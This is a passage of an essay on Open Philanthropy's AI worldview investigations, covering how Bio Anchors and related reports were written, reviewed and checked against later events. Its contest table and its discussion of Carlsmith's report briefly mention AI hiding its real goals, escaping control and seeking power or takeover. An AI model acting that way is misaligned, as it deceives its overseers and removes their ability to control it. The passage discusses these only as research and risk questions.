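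GiveWell became much more successful with donors once its staff could give satisfying answers to an hour of questions. They could show that they had thought about each question more than the donor had, and that a better answer would take perhaps 10 to 100 more hours of work. Karnofsky estimates that GiveWell's C-hardness was about ten hours at that time. He guesses that its A-hardness later passed 100 hours, but thinks ten hours of C-hardness was the right first target.

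This test helps explain why defensive writing wastes time. A critic of Bio Anchors would go straight to the training computation and the weights on the biological anchors, so ten good pages on machine learning theory would not delay them. To make the report harder to refute, Cotra had to work on the parts she found most uncomfortable.

The test relies on authors' guesses about how many hours a serious critic would need to refute a report, and until one tries, they are likely to guess too high. A report can also become harder to refute by claiming very little. Karnofsky notes that when a report does not claim much rigour, the critic often has to show that its argument is "basically noise". A forecast with a very wide range of dates could pass the test and still be of little use to a funder.

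### Whom to hire

Before the team properly began, Open Philanthropy had learned how hard it was to identify people for this work. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a three-month paid trial that started in September 2018 with 12 candidates. The jobs covered several kinds of research, including investigating key beliefs. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, plus one applicant who had done so well on the written tests that no trial was needed.

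More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés, but in most cases the hiring committee could not tell who suited the work until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so Muehlhauser had no finished examples to show people. The candidates were unsure how he would judge them, and they found the trial more stressful than he had expected. He thought producing training materials and examples could take years. The lack of finished reports therefore made it harder to find the people the team needed to finish them.

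Several of the traits that Muehlhauser listed in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* would help with the problems that Cotra and Karnofsky described. Researchers who are good at dividing up a vague question will find it easier to write an outline early, even though no field has defined the task. Those who are happy to rely on experts have less need to prove their own knowledge in the text. A willingness to leave side questions unfinished would have helped Karnofsky with his 48 websites.

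Muehlhauser also wanted people who cared most about what would affect a decision and who regularly discussed what to analyse next. He warned against being too attached to the academic freedom to follow whatever seems interesting. These habits help with isolation as well as detours. He advised researchers to contact others early, especially people who had succeeded at this kind of work, and pointed out that a busy person can easily reply that they have no time.

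His last requirement was the habits of good forecasters and reasoning transparency, which means showing readers what a claim rests on and how confident the author is. This is the best answer to physics envy, because a researcher who can call something an intuition and put a probability on it does not have to make it look like a proof.

Cotra thought that whether someone suited the job depended in large part on how they handled its emotional side, including the stress. In her view, researchers had to be arrogant enough to think they could answer such big questions, and fussy enough to make the answers one notch more rigorous than before. If they tried for ten notches, she said, they would be working on the report for 20 years.

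## Having a report reviewed and checking it against events

Open Philanthropy's researchers got feedback at two stages. Muehlhauser's advice in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* is mostly about the first. He tells authors to show people "early, scrappy drafts" and to ask about direction as well as substance. Someone who sees an outline in the second month can suggest a better question instead of mostly correcting details, as they would with 200 finished pages. In the second stage, shortly before publication, specialists reviewed the report and could catch errors in fields the author had learned only recently.

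### Showing what a claim rests on

Reviewers can help more when they can see which claims are weak. This is one reason Muehlhauser recommends reasoning transparency, even for sub-questions the author hasn't had time to settle.

In Bio Anchors, for example, Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra warned that she might have missed other studies because she had not searched the literature properly. She also chose not to examine Katja Grace's 2013 report in detail, because it mostly predated modern machine learning and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Instead, she relied on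 Paul Christiano's impression that it implied a halving every 13 to 36 months.

A reviewer can tell from this that the estimate depends heavily on one study of image recognition and one adviser's reading of another study. The estimate turned out to be among the least accurate numbers in the report.

### Expert review and its cost

Open Philanthropy published several economists' reviews of Davidson's report on explosive growth, including his exchanges with some of the sceptics. Readers could see which objections he had answered and which he had failed to settle.

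His next report, on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, had even more readers before publication. The acknowledgements in the *Takeoff speeds report* list 27 people who gave feedback, including economists, colleagues and some of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics. The review form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, included questions about which sections reviewers had read and how they would summarise the central approach. One reviewer had closely read the summaries, two technical sections and a short mathematical description, and skimmed the rest. Answers to these two questions help an author tell objections from misunderstandings and notice which parts nobody has checked.

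Much of the public evidence about how long this took comes from a December 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One commenter, whose description of his career fits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, wrote that worldview investigations generally took more than a year, and that the "last mile", when staff collected expert reviews, took up a significant part of that.

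Davidson's takeoff report appeared in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT. A second commenter, who had done much of the engineering for the report's model, said that the basic model and argument already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. This commenter was probably one of the people at the research group Epoch whom Davidson credits with coding the model. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and testing how robust the results were, and the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out.

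Shah rejected the cynical suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held back a report pointing to shorter timelines until such views became respectable. He argued that a large, dysfunctional organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy, and polished and released a long report within two months. The engineer's dates support him, but both men had ties to the work. One helped build the model, and the other had been at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

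The delay still meant that outsiders waited about a year for a correction to Bio Anchors that people inside Open Philanthropy could already use. Bio Anchors had left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative, and Davidson's model included it. Davidson could have posted the early model marked as unreviewed, much as Cotra had posted her report as a draft in 2020.

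### Paying outsiders to disagree

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy tried another kind of review, a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines or risk. The contest received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists six winning entries, which shared $225,000.

Yudkowsky later complained that all the money had predictably gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. The winning essays largely bear him out:

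| Prize | Winner | Argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates are too low for financial markets to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years | Longer timelines |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape control | Lower risk |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce AI that hides its real goals | Lower risk |
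| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable events in the past give a starting estimate for the chance of an AI takeover | Lower risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe | Lower risk, for that kind of AI |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking full account of uncertainty makes worlds with low risk more likely than the average estimate suggests | Lower risk |

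Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. The tournament's participants, too, were more sceptical than its own staff.

A staff member explained that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than they were. That explanation is incomplete, because a less sceptical essay could also have challenged the judges. Before the contest, their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so an essay defending 80% would have challenged all of them. Marius Hobbhahn entered *Disagreements with Bio Anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which did not win a prize.

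Yudkowsky took the pattern as a sign that the institution welcomed criticism only from the more respectable side. The list of winners can't prove that, because it also depends on how many good essays argued the other way. But readers could not easily tell from the contest what Open Philanthropy had learned. The judges said they did not endorse every winning argument, and the staff member said the essays had not moved their views "a ton". Commenters asked which arguments had changed anyone's probabilities, and at least one reader took the prizes as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought the problem less urgent.

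### How the inputs to Bio Anchors have held up

The inputs to Cotra's main forecast are easier to check than the forecast itself, which nobody can score yet. She defined transformative AI by world economic growth of 20-30% a year, which has not happened, and her median date for it was about 2050.

Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by about 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, while the tournament was still under way, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million. That was already more than the superforecasters expected for 2030.

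Cotra was much closer, but her exact figure is hard to check because companies rarely publish their costs. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. At that rate, a run would need about 7 × 10^26 operations to match her $1 billion. Companies also pay for experiments and failed runs, so their total spending on a model can be much higher.

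**Hardware prices.** Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found almost exactly that rate across 470 graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021. Most of those chips came out before her forecast, so their finding supports her reading of the past trend more than it tests her prediction.

**Algorithmic progress.** This was the clearest miss. Cotra made a separate assumption for each of her six biological comparisons, and each had a limit on how far the requirement could fall by 2100:

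| Comparison | Median operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
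| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in less than five months. Over five years, efficiency would improve about 7,800-fold, compared with three- to sixfold under Cotra's assumptions. She allowed the short-horizon comparison a hundredfold improvement for the whole century, which algorithms would reach in under three years at the estimated rate.

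The two rates measure slightly different things, because progress on benchmarks may not carry over to what a transformative system needs. But this difference does not easily explain such a large gap.

The computation needed to train a transformative system with 2020 algorithms was the most important input, and nobody can check this estimate directly because nobody has built such a system. As a rough calculation, if algorithms improved sixfold a year from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would equal about 5 × 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is half the short-horizon median and far above the lifetime median. With threefold improvement, the same run would equal only about 7 × 10^28, so the conclusion depends heavily on the rate. At the faster rate, training runs would test the short-horizon estimate in the next few years, much sooner than Cotra's model implied.

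### Revised forecasts

Cotra changed her mind well before most of this evidence appeared. In her two-year update of August 2022, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to about 35% and moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she now thought AI might need to do less to be transformative, because AI that could take over AI research, starting with programming, might be enough to bring about the other advances. She also thought it more likely that a model could learn what it needed from short tasks with quick feedback.

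She later shortened her timelines further. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave dates that implied a 25% chance of reaching a somewhat weaker milestone by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the chance that anyone could afford to train transformative AI was about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2032. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task they can do remotely. She thought automating the physical work of making more chips and robots might then take only one year or a few years.

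Many other forecasters also underestimated AI progress, as the superforecasters had underestimated spending. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, commissioned his own AI forecasts, which were also far too low. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it about 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. All these forecasts covered much shorter periods than Cotra's, so they show that her error was common, but not that her method was good.

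Some people think her original date may still be right. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that her definition was very demanding and put his own median for meeting it at about 2045. AI could outperform experts at most remote work years before the whole economy grew by 20% a year, as her definition requires.

### Whether the method was sound

In December 2021, Yudkowsky had attacked the method itself in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that engineers would not build intelligence the way nature had, so the computation used by brains or evolution was not a useful guide to how much they would need. Moravec had already tried something similar and failed. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's timelines were, if anything, too long. Karnofsky replied later that month that he found the model more useful for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

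Shah defended Bio Anchors as a flawed way to predict timelines, but better than any other that people had tried. He agreed that it rested on a strange assumption, that the gap between natural and artificial designs would be roughly the same for brains and AI as for eyes and cameras. The published support for this assumption was an eight-page document. Shah suggested testing it by choosing in advance which measures to compare, adding more examples, and checking whether the gap was also steady in 1950 or 2000. He doubted that this would have been a better use of time than Davidson's takeoff report.

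Another commenter questioned whether a weak argument should change anyone's mind just because it is the best available. People can produce weak arguments for almost any date, so a weak argument for 2050 is little evidence for that date. Shah replied that he gave Bio Anchors a medium chance of being a good general framework and trusted it more than his own intuitions about how close AGI was. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was less impressed, though he wrote that "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

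Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replaced the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. He compared her model to a climate model, which he thought was a better basis for forecasting than extending a line on a graph. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, people were choosing inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he accepted that they still played a central part.

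Both points are fair. The formula did not commit anyone to 2050, and its mistaken assumption about algorithms was easy to find and replace. But a model this flexible gives little reason to trust any particular date it produces.

### Whether the reports misdirected the money

Yudkowsky's 2025 post was mainly about funding. He believed that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI to take 30 years or more, had put the chance of AI ruin below 10%, and had made its grants accordingly. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views MIRI would have to address to get money. He wanted to know whether people with shorter timelines or greater fears had been able to direct substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT's release. Evidence that colleagues had been free to disagree would not change his mind.

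His example on risk was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

An author can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

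Shah largely accepted the description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, putting them at roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin, but he disagreed about the grants. Another commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, said that most of its AI safety funding had been aimed at cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures. A funder can think early AI is unlikely and still spend most of its money preparing for it, because there is more it can usefully do now if AI is coming soon. Karnofsky's 2016 essay supports this account, since he made AI a high priority because of a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years.

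Yudkowsky replied that researchers still learn what their funder wants to hear, and that money offered "just in case" tends to produce harmful papers. Shah remembered the opposite problem from his time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, when someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him what they believed about a question for fear that grantees would adopt the same view.

Open Philanthropy's defenders had a weaker answer to criticism about publicity. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the organisation. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would rush into AI without worrying about the danger. The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum that he also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter AI timelines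 than those in Cotra's report.

If they are right, someone who read only Bio Anchors would have been misled about what many of the funder's advisers thought. Cotra warned that the report was not an institutional view, but readers could not tell from that warning that the views around her tended to be more urgent. Yudkowsky therefore has a stronger case about what Open Philanthropy published than about what it funded.
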